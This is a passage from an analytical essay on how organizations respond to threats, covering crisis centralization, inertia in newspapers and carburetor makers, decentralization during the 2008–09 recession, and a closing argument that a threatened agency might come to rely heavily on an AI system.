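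The 1993 article came out of research at the Crisis Research Center, which Rosenthal founded at Leiden University in the late 1980s. The center's researchers made field observations while crises were still fresh and used case studies to test hypotheses about how governments decide. According to Boin and colleagues' summary, the researchers found that leaders concentrated on removing the immediate threat, but they also found a lot of improvisation, friction between government bodies and decentralized decision making. These case studies are enough to refute the claim that governments always centralize, but they can't establish how often governments do. In *Decision Making and Coordinating*, Boin, 't Hart and colleagues (2016) went on to call top-down command and control a myth.

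### Formal powers that move up afterward

Formal crisis powers in the Netherlands have still moved to higher levels of government, mostly in the years after a crisis. In 2000, an explosion at a fireworks factory in Enschede killed 23 people and overwhelmed the local emergency services. A few months later, a fire at a New Year's Eve party in a Volendam bar killed 14 teenagers. The national government then organized firefighting and emergency health services into 25 safety regions. Under a law that took effect in 2010, the mayor of the largest city in each region directs the response to a crisis there.

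Fear of terrorism centralized power further. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the murders of the politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002 and the filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004, the government appointed a national coordinator for counterterrorism. The coordinator soon took on public order and other security matters, and the coordinator's organization now houses the national crisis center, where ministers meet in an emergency.

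Boin and colleagues connect these reforms to what they call the centralization reflex, the idea that crisis management works better when power is concentrated at the top. But the law took effect ten years after the explosion, so it wasn't a reflex in the psychological sense. The legislators had time and detailed inquiry reports, so neither stress nor overload explains what they did. They were also correcting a real weakness, because the inquiries had found that emergency services in different municipalities needed to work together better.

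Leaders may also want to centralize before there is a crisis. Declaring a crisis gives them more authority, so those who want more authority have a reason to call a problem a crisis, or to leave it alone until it becomes one. Boin and colleagues found that Dutch newspapers increasingly used the word "crisis" together with "policy" from 2006 onward, although the number of disasters and attacks had not noticeably risen. They acknowledge they can't prove a link between this trend and the growth of executive power.

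## Falling back on established routines

The last step in the 1981 model is the well-learned response. This may be a simple habit for one person, but for an organization it is a routine that several people can carry out together without working out who does what.

When sales fall at a company that makes brass door locks, the sales office might offer locksmiths a discount while the factory schedules a long run of the best-selling lock and the finance department approves both on an existing form. A researcher can establish whether this is a well-learned response by checking how often the company did it in earlier years and how quickly it gets under way. It's best to check this before looking at what the company did under threat. Most organizations have many practiced routines, and this company may be as used to closing workshops as to offering discounts, so a researcher who starts from what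 it did can trace almost any response to an old routine.

Keeping to a routine may be the right decision. Suppose hotels start replacing brass locks with key cards, and a lock company keeps making brass locks. Its later profits are a poor guide to whether it was being rigid, because a decision can turn out well or badly however carefully the managers made it. How they reached the decision is better evidence. They might have worked out what an electronic lock would cost to develop, and agreed to reconsider if a fifth of their hotel customers switched. If a fifth do switch, the managers may look at the figures again and have good reasons to carry on, but if they just raise the limit to a third, they are probably being rigid.

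Even rigid persistence needn't result from a threat. If eight in ten lock makers stay with brass when their sales are in danger, and eight in ten also stay with it when their sales are secure, the threat has made no difference and the persistence is ordinary inertia. The hypothesis is that threatened firms stick to their routines more than they otherwise would, but the three company cases in the 1981 article don't include that comparison.

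### Newspapers on a screen

In *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert followed eight newspapers over several years as they responded to digital publishing. He compared how their managers saw the new medium, how much they invested in it and how they ran their online ventures. Newspapers were still earning well from print, so most of the harm was still to come, as the 1981 definition of a threat requires.

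Gilbert used the cases to divide inertia into two kinds. *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of later research from the business school ESCP, describes resource rigidity as a failure to change what an organization invests in, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes that use the investment.

Perceived threat overcame resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse. Managers who saw digital publishing as a threat to the newspaper committed money to it. But authority over the new ventures contracted, experimentation fell, and managers concentrated on the resources they already had. They tended to reproduce the printed newspaper on a screen, although the new medium allowed them to publish and sell advertising in quite different ways.

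The lock maker might do something similar. Afraid of losing its hotel customers, it spends $5 million on an electronic lock. But it gives the project to its brass engineers, who spend three years testing the hinge and handle for wear, and it sells the lock through locksmiths. The company appears from its accounts to be transforming itself, but the hotels get a very durable lock whose software nobody updates.

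Gilbert's remedy was to set up the new business as a separate unit. The parent company's managers could still see a threat and so keep funding it, while the people running the unit could see an opportunity and work in new ways.

This distinction helps explain why studies of threatened firms conflict. A researcher could have concluded that threat cures inertia by looking only at the newspapers' budgets, or that it causes inertia by looking only at their websites. Most research on missed targets and risk-taking resembles the study of budgets. Audia and Greve's figures on machinery, for example, can't show whether the Japanese shipyards changed how they built ships. Prospect theory could therefore be right about how threatened firms spend money, and the threat-rigidity hypothesis right about how they work. George and colleagues expected the two patterns to occur separately, but at Gilbert's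 newspapers they occurred in the same venture.

The newspapers' spending on the new medium, like Penn Central's dividends, fits poorly with the prediction that threatened organizations conserve resources. But authority did contract, as the model predicts, and this happened alongside the familiar routines, as expected if one leads to the other.

Eight newspapers are a small sample from a single industry. The effect of threat is also hard to separate from the effect of the money that came with it. A publisher may not notice an online venture with two employees, but may take charge of one with fifty because it costs more. A publisher who has spent thirty years in print might then run it like a newspaper even without feeling threatened.

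### Booksellers and phone companies

FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Gilbert's study and records its outcome as mixed. That attempt, *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021), used extensive data on how German book retailers and European mobile operators responded to change over time.

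According to ESCP, Gilbert had argued that seeing a change as a threat was both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity. The new cases contradicted both claims. To explain the cases, König and colleagues distinguished expected gain or loss from perceived control, much as Srivastava did.

A threat is neither sufficient nor necessary for companies to invest in the new field. Expecting a loss led them to invest only when managers felt moderately in control. A plausible reason is that managers who feel helpless see no point in spending, while those who feel fully in control see no hurry. Companies also invested when managers expected a gain, at least if the managers considered the change especially important and felt strongly that they could control it.

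This may also explain why the small Japanese shipbuilders were cautious. If seeing a threat were enough to make a firm invest, they should have invested more. Their managers may have felt that they had little control over whether the firm survived, although Audia and Greve had no data on the managers' perceptions.

In their replication, König and colleagues also found that when managers expected a loss and felt little control, resource rigidity could get worse and make routine rigidity worse in turn. This could happen if a new venture without a budget has to borrow its parent's staff, computers and suppliers, and takes on their working methods too. In Gilbert's account, a threatened firm spends money on the new field but works there in the old way. The replication suggests that it may also withhold the money and still work in the old way. For example, if the lock maker's managers think key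 cards will ruin them whatever they do, they may lend the project only two brass engineers on Friday afternoons.

Both studies found that a separate unit helps. König and colleagues add that people in such a unit develop their own identity, which leads them to expect gains and to feel in control. ESCP advises managers to frame change as either a loss or a gain to release money, and to manage how much control people feel they have. If both framings can release money, talking about gains seems safer, since frightening people may also make them cling to their routines.

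The revised theory is more believable than a rule that threat always releases money, but it has more conditions, and König and colleagues derived it from the cases it explains. A researcher who knows the outcome of a case could easily read "moderate" control into it. A proper test would use other industries and rate the managers' sense of control before looking at what their companies spent.

### Carburetor makers that fought back

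In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* (2012), Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow dispute the idea that threatened firms cling to what they know. They argue that firms facing a new technology respond rationally, actively and inventively. Their evidence comes from the makers of carburetors, the devices that mixed fuel with air in most car engines until electronic fuel injection replaced them. Across twenty years of data on the whole industry, they found that these firms' efforts to innovate led to an unexpected jump in the old technology's performance. They call this a "last gasp" and say it can either give firms false hope or push the new technology back.

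Furr and Snow later described three strategies in *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, which covers 1979 to 1992. Some firms extended the old technology by improving their carburetors. Others made hybrids that combined a carburetor with electronic injection, as a bridge to the new technology. A firm could also retreat to a niche where carburetors still had an advantage.

Furr and Snow estimate in *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, a summary for managers in INSEAD Knowledge, that the improvements from these strategies slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25%, or one year. About 18% of car models kept their carburetors for an extra year, which brought carburetor makers significant revenue. Firms that concentrated on carburetors improved them faster than before fuel injection appeared, but ended up with a much smaller and more specialized group of customers.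 Firms that made hybrids were more likely to survive and to switch successfully to fuel injection.

Some of the last gasp may be an illusion. The strategy writer Rita McGrath, summarizing Snow's research, explains that an old technology is replaced first in the uses it suits worst. Suppose carburetors score 60 out of 100 in half of all car models and 80 in the other half, for an average of 70. If every model in the weaker half switches to fuel injection, the average for carburetors rises to 80 even though no carburetor has improved. The firms that concentrated on carburetors ended up with fewer and more specialized customers, so this effect may explain part of their gain, but it can't easily explain the hybrid makers' success in fuel injection.

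Furr and Snow's strongest argument is that firms can't know in advance which new technologies will succeed. People once expected turbine-powered cars to transform the industry, and a carmaker that ignored them lost nothing. A carburetor maker in 1980 couldn't be sure that fuel injection would turn out differently. *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, an earlier article by Ron Adner and Snow, likewise treats staying with an old technology as a real alternative to transforming the firm. It distinguishes racing, which means improving the old technology to fight off the new one, from retreat, which means finding customers for whom the old technology is still the better choice. The lock maker could race by making brass locks that are harder to pick, or retreat by giving up on hotels and selling to the owners of historic houses, who don't want card readers on their doors.

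But a firm can be active and inventive and still be rigid in Gilbert's sense. One that responds to fuel injection by designing a better carburetor may work hard and produce excellent engineering, yet its money still goes into carburetors and the same engineers do the same kind of work. This fits the threat-rigidity hypothesis rather well, even if the decision was also sensible. Retreat is a mixed case, because the product stays the same but the firm has to learn to sell to different customers.

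The hybrids are a better counterexample, since a firm that made one had to spend money on the new technology and learn something about electronics. Even so, a firm could make a hybrid without changing its routines. A printed newspaper reproduced on a screen also combines an old product with a new technology. The strength of the counterexample depends on whether making the hybrid changed what the firm could do, and there is some evidence that it did. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that hybrid makers used knowledge of the new technology to improve their current products, and that those with better hybrids went on to make better products in the next generation.

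That is good evidence that threatened firms can learn, but weaker evidence that making hybrids caused them to survive, because a firm with good engineers was probably more likely both to make a hybrid and to survive without one. The carburetor research also compares products and survival, so it can't show who made the decisions or how many options they considered. And these firms had more than a decade to adapt, while a hospital or ministry that has to respond within days can't learn a new technology this way.

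### Radical ideas before a layoff

An organization also depends on its employees to suggest alternatives to the usual response. Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues examined what happens to people who do in *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival* (2023). They distinguish incremental ideas, which slightly modify existing products or practices, from radical ones, which break with them. For a clothing shop, displaying a different brand on its mannequins would be incremental, while closing its shops and selling online would be radical. They predicted that managers under threat would favor people with incremental ideas, because those ideas resemble well-learned responses, and rate people with radical ones lower.

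Their first study took place in a North American technology company whose new flagship product was failing. Before the company announced the poor sales, 186 employees rated how often they had ideas of each kind. About two months later, their managers rated each person's performance as low, medium or high. Another two months later, the company laid off about a third of its workforce.

The managers gave somewhat better ratings to employees who reported more incremental ideas and somewhat worse ratings to those who reported more radical ones. Employees with better ratings were more likely to keep their jobs. Halinski and colleagues therefore estimate that, through the ratings, incremental ideas improved employees' chances of surviving the layoff and radical ideas reduced them.

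However, employees who reported more radical ideas lost their jobs about as often as everyone else. The simple correlation with keeping one's job was −.01 for radical ideas and .07 for incremental ones, both close to zero. Radical ideas had a correlation of −.15 with performance ratings, which accounts for only about 2% of the differences in ratings. The whole company was also under threat, so there was no unthreatened group for comparison, and managers might have marked down people with radical ideas in a good year too.

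Two experiments addressed this last problem. Halinski and colleagues asked 410 managers in one experiment and 565 in the other to imagine working at a fast-growing technology company and to rate an employee. In the first, the company's own new product had either failed or succeeded. In the second, it was a competitor's product that had failed or succeeded. Some managers read about an employee who constantly proposed radical ideas, and others about one who followed company procedures. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

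| Situation | Employee with radical ideas | Employee who follows procedures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own product succeeds (low threat) | 4.19 | 4.17 | +0.02 |
| Own product fails (high threat) | 3.31 | 3.64 | −0.33 |
| Competitor's product fails (low threat) | 3.95 | 4.05 | −0.10 |
| Competitor's product succeeds (high threat) | 3.67 | 3.88 | −0.21 |

Threat lowered the ratings of both employees, although neither had done anything differently. The rating of the employee with radical ideas fell by an extra 0.35 points in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. Both extra drops were barely statistically significant.

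The larger penalty is also easier to justify. A manager whose company has just lost a lot of money on a new product has some reason to be wary of an employee who keeps proposing more. That reason is absent when the threat is a competitor's successful new product, and the company may then need radical ideas more than before. So the smaller penalty in the second experiment is probably the better estimate of the effect of threat itself.

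The predicted advantage for incremental ideas did not appear in either experiment. A later look at the data suggested that it existed among managers who did not much like creativity themselves, but the evidence was borderline. The experiments are modest evidence that threat makes managers less welcoming to radical ideas, and little evidence that it makes them reward small improvements.

If companies did lay off people with radical ideas, rigidity could outlast the threat, since the people who would propose alternatives would be gone. The near-zero correlations in the field study give little reason to think this happened there. Poor ratings might still have the same effect if the employees who stay learn to keep their ideas to themselves. Halinski and colleagues did not test this, or whether the managers' ratings stemmed from overload, a wish for control or a wish to save money.

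### Tools in use before the threat

If threat can release money without changing routines, an organization may buy a new tool in a crisis and go on working as before. The hypothesis therefore predicts that an organization under threat will rely more on a tool that was already part of a practiced routine. It should ignore a tool it would have to adopt during the threat, or buy the tool and use it like whatever it had before.

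Suppose the lock maker's purchasing department has used a forecasting program every Monday for six years to decide how much brass to order. When the bank threatens to recall the company's loans, the department will probably keep ordering what the program recommends, and may stop calling locksmiths to check its figures. A competitor that buys the same program in the week its own bank makes such a threat will probably keep calling locksmiths, and its sales manager may print out the forecast only when it supports what he already thinks.

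A company can own a tool without having practiced with it, and practice with one decision may not carry over to another. Using the program to order brass for six years doesn't make it the usual way to choose which workshop to close. If the directors centralize decisions in response to the threat, they may also take over brass ordering from the only people who habitually use the program. The directors' own well-learned response might be to call the company's accountant, so centralization could reduce the company's reliance on a tool that had been part of its routine for years.

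To predict whether an organization will turn to a tool such as an AI system in a crisis, one would therefore need to know how often the people who will be in charge have already used it for that kind of decision.

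## When centralization helps and when it harms

Some organizations centralize in a crisis and others don't, and either response can be a mistake. Suppose a recession cuts sales at a dairy company with five plants. Headquarters can order changes that a plant manager would resist, such as dropping a cheese she spent ten years developing. It can also stop two plants from undercutting each other with the same supermarket chain. But a plant manager who hears from a local grocer that shoppers want bigger, cheaper tubs of yogurt can start filling them two days later. Headquarters might not notice the change in demand until it studies the sales figures a month later.

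Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, call the argument for letting headquarters decide the "centralist" view and the argument for letting plant managers decide the "localist" view. Managers looking for advice during the recession of 2008–09 could find both. They note that the Economist Intelligence Unit published an article favoring decentralization in June 2009, and another six months later in which it told firms to centralize.

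### DuPont in 1920 and 1921

The chemical company DuPont had the same argument in an earlier recession, as the business historian Alfred Chandler recounts in *Strategy and structure* (1990, first published in 1962). DuPont had centralized further in 1919, giving a great deal of authority to company-wide departments for functions such as manufacturing and sales. This suited explosives, its main business, better than newer consumer products such as paint.

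Early in 1920, a committee of young managers proposed giving each product line its own division. The president and senior managers refused because they feared losing the efficiency each function had built up over the years. They wanted to give headquarters better information instead, and the company settled on a compromise.

In 1921 DuPont lost heavily on every product except explosives. One senior manager, F. W. Pickard, called for a "dictator" with "absolute jurisdiction over personnel." Another, H. Fletcher Brown, argued that decentralizing would help the business "adjust itself to present conditions." Brown's side won after months of debate and worsening results. In September 1921, the head of each product department received full authority over its operations, subject only to the executive committee.

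A serious threat led DuPont to adopt a new way of working, the opposite of what the threat-rigidity hypothesis predicts. But the young managers had drawn up the plan more than a year earlier, in calmer conditions. Top management also kept an important role. American Heritage describes the structure that Chandler traced at DuPont and other large companies as decentralized divisions with centrally coordinated control. General Motors reorganized because of the same recession, but Alfred Sloan aimed to coordinate the company's units better. Whether a company should centralize or decentralize may therefore depend on how centralized it already is.

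DuPont later regained its strength, and Aghion and colleagues credit the new structure. One company's recovery is weak evidence that the structure was responsible, especially since the recession also ended. Brown may not have won on the merits, since Link (2013), writing about General Motors and Ford, suggests that politics mattered more, and managerial efficiency less, in shaping such companies than Chandler appreciated.

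### When headquarters can tell what went wrong

Aghion and colleagues express the trade-off in a simple model. Suppose the dairy's plant manager must decide whether to launch a new yogurt. She knows the outcome of each choice, but headquarters doesn't. She picks the one she prefers, and with probability *α* it is also the more profitable one. If it isn't, the company loses *k*.

If headquarters leaves the decision to her, the expected loss is (1 − *α*)*k*. If it centralizes, it pays *C* to monitor early results, and with probability *P* it can work out from them what she did. It then corrects her choice if the choice was bad for the company. The expected loss falls to (1 − *P*)(1 − *α*)*k*, but the company also pays *C*. Centralizing therefore gains

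*P*(1 − *α*)*k* − *C*.

*P* depends on turbulence. The early results equal the effect of her choice (1 if she launches, 0 if she doesn't) plus noise, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*u* and *u*. When *u* is 0.5, the results lie between −0.5 and 0.5 if she doesn't launch and between 0.5 and 1.5 if she does, so headquarters can always tell. When *u* is 2, the two ranges are −2 to 2 and −1 to 3. Only a result below −1 or above 2 reveals her choice, which happens one time in four whether or not she launches. In general, *P* is 1/(2*u*), up to a maximum of 1.

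Suppose *α* is 0.6, *k* is $10 million and *C* is $2 million. Leaving the decision to the manager then costs $4 million on average. When *u* is 0.5, headquarters catches every bad choice and pays only the $2 million for monitoring, so centralizing saves $2 million. When *u* is 2, headquarters catches a quarter of the bad choices, and centralizing costs $1 million more than leaving the decision to the manager. Centralizing breaks even when *u* is 1.

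The study's manuscript gives a different expression for *P*, which becomes 2/(1 + 2*u*) when the actions are one unit apart. It treats every possible result as equally likely, although results in the middle are more common because either choice can produce them. With this expression, centralizing when *u* is 2 would lose $0.4 million instead of $1 million. *P* still falls as turbulence rises, so the argument doesn't depend on which expression is right.

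A recession can change both *u* and *k*. Markets become harder to read, which favors leaving decisions to the manager. But a bad choice may also cost more, because the owners have their wealth in the company and the manager doesn't, and because talk of cuts creates mistrust between plants and headquarters. If *k* doubles to $20 million while *u* is 2, the company breaks even again, and if *k* rises further, it should centralize despite the turbulence. So under this model, whether a company should centralize in a recession depends on how much *u* and *k* each change. A preliminary draft by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2014) assumed that bad times bring managers' incentives closer together, whereas the later model assumes they move further apart. This change suggests that the explanation is less settled than the finding itself.

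The model also helps distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Headquarters can have the formal authority to overrule the manager, but she keeps much of the real authority if headquarters can't tell when to overrule her.

This matters for threat rigidity because the 1981 hypothesis predicts that an organization will concentrate control and restrict its information at the same time. If plant managers stop sending bad news, *P* falls even in a calm market, and headquarters takes control just as it becomes less able to use that control well. The model probably understates the harm, because its headquarters intervenes only when it knows what the manager did. Real executives who receive misleading reports may confidently overrule good decisions.

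### Factories in the recession

Aghion and colleagues tested the two views by comparing manufacturers across industries, some of which the recession hit much harder than others. For one sample, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries, mostly in the summer of 2006. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on new products, sales and marketing, and hiring. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how the firms were doing financially. The other sample came from a US Census Bureau survey of plants whose headquarters were elsewhere. The main results cover 1,330 firms in the first sample and 8,800 plants in the second.

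The researchers measured how hard the recession hit by comparing exports in 2008–09 with exports in 2006–07. For the ten countries they used the exports of each firm's industry in its own country, and for the American plants the exports of the products each plant made. Exports are a useful measure because they depend heavily on demand in other countries, which a single firm can do little about. Sales changed by these average amounts per year, where "decentralized" means above the average score:

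| Sample | Exports did not fall | Exports fell |
|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, centralized firms | −2.8% | −11.0% |
| Ten countries, decentralized firms | −3.5% | −8.2% |
| United States, centralized plants | −5.8% | −11.1% |
| United States, decentralized plants | −6.3% | −8.0% |

These figures are the ones plotted in the manuscript, but its text gives 11.8% for the centralized firms in the hard-hit industries of the ten countries. In both samples, decentralized businesses did about three percentage points a year better where exports fell, and slightly worse where they didn't.

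In a regression on the ten-country sample, when exports in an industry fell by 20%, annual sales growth fell by about 1.2 percentage points at an average firm, but by only 0.4 points at a firm one standard deviation more decentralized. The difference was about half as large among the American plants.

Productivity and profits also held up better at decentralized businesses in both samples, although the profit result was statistically significant only in the United States. This suggests that plant managers did not protect their sales simply by letting costs rise.

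It is fairly likely that decentralization itself helped firms in the recession, although decentralized firms are not a random selection and might simply be better firms. If they were generally better run, they should have done better in ordinary years too. But Aghion and colleagues found no such advantage in the same industries before the recession, and the gap that opened in 2008 had closed about five years later. The result also held when they accounted for management quality, and when they compared more and less decentralized plants within the same company.

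### Was turbulence the reason?

To test whether turbulence explained the advantage, Aghion and colleagues measured how quickly plants changed their products. Their measure, product churn, is the number of products a plant added or dropped between two censuses, divided by the average number it made at the two. If a dairy plant makes ten products at one census, then drops three and adds five, it makes twelve at the next, and its churn is 8/11, or about 0.73.

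Decentralized plants did relatively better in industries where churn had increased most. When the researchers accounted for this, the advantage associated with falling exports shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. In the ten-country sample, a similar test using the volatility of share prices reduced the advantage by about a third. Turbulence therefore seems to explain part of the estimated advantage, but most of it remained after either test. Some of the remainder may be due to turbulence that these measures missed.

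The kind of decision delegated also mattered. NBER's *Decentralization Helps Firms Cope with Downturns* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that firms did better if they delegated decisions about what to produce than if they delegated only decisions about labor and equipment. We would expect this if plant managers' main advantage was knowing their customers. The dairy's plant manager knows which tubs the grocer wants, but she may know no more than headquarters about the price of a new filling machine.

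Aghion and colleagues also considered whether fear of bankruptcy had made managers work harder for the company, which would make delegation safer. Accounting for firms' debts and their exposure to failing banks barely changed the result. But that test used only about 2,000 American observations, and many of its estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

The study's figures for whole economies are much less reliable. NBER reports that decentralization could account for about 16% of the gap between American growth after the recession and the slower growth of the other countries. The average in the later manuscript is 15%, but the figures for individual countries range from nearly all of the gap for France and Japan to almost none for Britain. Sweden was more decentralized than the United States but still grew more slowly, and leaving it out more than doubles the average,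 to 32%.

### Structure before the crisis and changes during it

The study compares firms that were centralized before the recession with firms that weren't, so it can't show what happens to a firm that centralizes because of a crisis, which is what the threat-rigidity hypothesis is about. When headquarters takes over its plants' decisions in an emergency, the plant managers are used to making those decisions and the executives aren't, unlike in a firm that has always been centralized. Such a firm might do worse than either kind of firm in the study, or better than both if headquarters could still draw on the managers' knowledge.

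Some firms may also be in the wrong group. A firm that scored as decentralized in 2006 could have centralized in late 2008 and done well for that reason. Aghion and colleagues argue that firms change their structure slowly, but their estimates of how slowly differ between two samples. In the American data, 96.5% of a plant's difference from the average persisted from one year to the next, compared with 70.7% in the international data. Over three years, this would leave about 90% of the difference in the American data and 35% in the international data. They expect the true figure to lie between the two, because faulty memories make the American figure too high and measurement errors make the international figure too low.

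The American data also depend on memory, because the Census Bureau asked plant managers in 2010 how their plants had made decisions in 2005. A manager whose plant had come through the recession well might remember having more freedom than she had. The survey also missed the managers of plants that had closed. The international interviews took place before the recession, so they don't have the memory problem, and the similar results from the two samples are reassuring.

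The finding that badly hit businesses tended to decentralize afterward is weaker than the one about sales, because relatively few of the international firms answered the questions twice. It is some evidence against the idea that threatened firms always centralize, but a firm could centralize for the first few months and delegate more later.

The decisions in this study mostly concerned products and customers over several years. A plant manager who misjudges the demand for yogurt can try again next quarter. The results may not apply well to a chemical leak, where one mistake can't be undone and everyone has to evacuate by the same road.

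### Plants that share their trucks

In the model, the manager's decision affects only her own plant. But suppose the dairy's five plants share one fleet of delivery trucks. A grocer asks one plant to deliver at six in the morning instead of nine. If the manager agrees without consulting anyone, another plant will have no trucks at six. If she knows this, she may refuse the grocer even though the change would be worth making. Headquarters knows less about the grocer, but it can change all five schedules together.

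*Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2014) uses a mathematical model to show that a centralized company can adapt better to local conditions even when local managers know more about those conditions. This can happen even if everyone has nearly the same interests. Stronger competition, which makes adapting more important, can therefore favor centralization.

Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021), in *Coordination and Organization Design*, looked for this pattern in twelve large general stores around Tokyo, all run by the same retailer. They surveyed 189 managers of departments such as fish, cosmetics and children's clothes, and had usable data on 168. They measured each manager's authority by counting how many of fifteen possible tasks, including pricing and training, belonged to the manager's job. They measured how unpredictable demand was with survey answers and with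 the gap between planned and actual monthly sales.

Managers facing less predictable demand had more tasks when they had only a moderate need to coordinate with other departments, but fewer when that need was high. On average, unpredictability made no significant difference, so a study that ignored coordination would have missed both effects. Managers lost only five tasks, those that required the most coordination, including marketing, customer service and online sales. A fish manager might keep control over the price of tuna, for example, but not over a promotion that involves the whole store.

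Dessein and colleagues also separated unpredictable conditions from conditions that are hard for a superior to understand. When a store manager had little experience compared with a department manager, the department manager had more tasks, whether or not the job needed much coordination. This supports Aghion and colleagues' argument about local knowledge, but suggests that turbulence alone doesn't always favor delegation.

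The Tokyo study describes how a retailer distributed its tasks, but it doesn't show that this improved store performance. The retailer also had years of ordinary changes in demand in which to work out who should do what, while a company in a sudden crisis may have to guess which decisions need coordinating.

Dessein and colleagues note that coordination plays no role in the recession study's analysis. The later manuscript includes an indirect check, in which the results hardly changed for firms with several plants, operations in different countries or other features that should make coordination more important. Decentralization may have had such a clear advantage in the recession study partly because the plants could often act alone.

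### Involving department heads in American cities

Headquarters and local managers can also share decisions. In *Not Too Much, Not Too Little*, Altamimi, Liu and Jimenez (2022) placed decision making on a scale from a city's chief executive making nearly all major decisions to lower-level employees helping shape strategy. The researchers used a national survey of midsized and large American city governments to study four kinds of change: reorganizing, contracting out services, adopting technology and using information about performance.

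Moderate arrangements worked better for carrying out these changes than either extreme, and the best one depended on the change. In an article for ICMA, an association of local government managers, Altamimi recommends involving department heads in a reorganization. Employees may resist having their units merged or their jobs redefined, and department heads have enough influence over them to settle disputes and keep the work moving. They can also help the chief executive handle more information than one person could. For a less disruptive change, such as a new computer system, Altamimi recommends letting employees take part in the decisions that affect them.

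These results suggest that a city will find changes harder to carry out if a threat pushes it toward having one person decide everything. But the survey measured the implementation of changes in general, so Altamimi's advice about crises is an extrapolation. A city can also successfully carry out a change it later regrets, such as merging its parks and roads departments. And since cities seem to choose their arrangements partly to suit the change they are making, it's hard to tell how much the arrangement contributed to the result.

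### Incident command, high reliability and crew training

In Aghion and colleagues' model, headquarters gains less from centralizing when the manager wants what the company needs (a high *α*), because it rarely has to correct the manager. It gains more when it knows when to step in (a high *P*). An organization can try to raise either value before a crisis, and emergency services and dangerous industries have developed several ways to do so.

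Incident command mainly raises *α*. American fire services developed it after the California wildfires of 1970, when agencies fighting the same fires had trouble working together. A commander sets objectives for a fixed period, often 12 or 24 hours. Each person reports to one supervisor, who is responsible for only a handful of people, which limits overload. Crews have considerable freedom in how they carry out their part. If the objective is to keep a fire north of a highway, a crew leader who sees the wind change can move her crew without waiting for the commander to understand what she has seen.

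This combines central objectives with local action, but it is hard to measure how much it helps, because fires differ greatly and nearly every American emergency agency now uses some version of incident command, leaving few others for comparison. A shared objective also doesn't help if it's wrong. The commander needs to know if the fire has already crossed the highway, so incident command can still fail if crews are reluctant to report bad news.

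*Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) proposes two other remedies for rigid responses: the principles of high-reliability organizations and crew resource management. High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, do dangerous work with few serious accidents. Researchers found that their staff report small errors, distrust simple explanations and, in an emergency, let whoever knows most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier, a junior sailor who sees a tool on the flight deck can stop a landing. The crisis units that some Italian hospital executives formed during the pandemic, with members chosen for what they knew, worked on a similar principle.

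The evidence for these principles comes mostly from organizations that researchers chose because they were already safe. Less safe organizations might do many of the same things, so the studies can't show how many accidents the principles prevent. Letting the expert decide is also easier on a flight deck, where everyone has a defined job, than in a company facing a new kind of threat.

Crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines began in the 1980s, mainly raises *P*. The captain still makes the final decision but is more likely to learn that something is wrong. The accident records that Becker and Ayton analyzed don't clearly show a benefit, but they can't show how many accidents would have happened without the training.

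Kamphuis's experiment with Dutch officer cadets is better evidence that training can help. Threat weakened coordination only in the untrained teams. But the cadets' training differed from an airline's, and they used it soon afterward, whereas a pilot may need it years later.

Plotnick and colleagues' article combines theory with results from several fields, and its recommendations still need testing in organizations under real threat. A later chapter by Plotnick and Turoff, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, extends the advice to emergency management and to companies that need to keep operating through a disruption. Researchers could test the advice by training staff at some of a company's sites and not others, then comparing what information reached each site's managers in the next emergency and who made the decisions.

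These remedies, like the lock maker's forecasting program, will probably help only if people already use them routinely when the threat arrives. If a company first hands out an incident command chart when a crisis begins, its managers will probably call the same people they always call.

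## The case that a threatened institution would rely on one AI system

Suppose a national food-safety agency uses an AI system every morning to summarize reports from laboratories, hospitals and its five regional offices. People start falling seriously ill in three cities, nobody knows which food is responsible, and the minister says publicly that the agency may not survive another failure. The argument that the agency would come to rely on its AI system has five steps:

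1. Threat concentrates decisions, so the choice of which food to recall passes from the regional offices to the director and two deputies.
2. These three people have more to read than they can manage, so they consult fewer sources.
3. An AI system that condenses all the reports into one picture relieves them of much of the reading.
4. They already use the system routinely and think it competent.
5. The system therefore becomes their main channel of information. It gains real authority over the recall, while the director keeps the formal authority to order it.

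The whole argument is less certain than any of its steps. If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about one time in six. But the agency could also come to rely on the system in fewer steps. If the regional offices kept their authority and all consulted the same system, the system would have much the same influence as if decisions had moved to the director.

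No study found so far directly tests the whole argument. To do so, researchers would put some teams under threat and not others, give all of them the same AI system and human advisers, and record whom each team asked and whose advice changed its decision.

The closest study seems to be Christopher Whyte's "Bolts from the blue", which Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School has summarized. In two large crisis simulations, military and policy professionals worked without AI, with AI as a support tool, or with AI that could make decisions on its own. They hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people usually do in a crisis when it was only a tactical aid.

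This counts against the idea that frightened officials gladly hand decisions to a machine. It is less of a problem for the argument above, because the director there never formally hands over any decisions. The study tested how AI affects people in a crisis, but since all the participants faced one, it can't show how a crisis changes their use of AI.

### Whether AI helps leaders centralize

The evidence on whether threat concentrates decisions is mixed. Managers became slightly more directive early in the pandemic, but governments in crisis have also decentralized or failed to decide at all. The argument can still hold if only some threatened institutions centralize. It would be stronger if AI made centralizing easier, because without help, a director who takes over five regional investigations will probably have to give some of them back.

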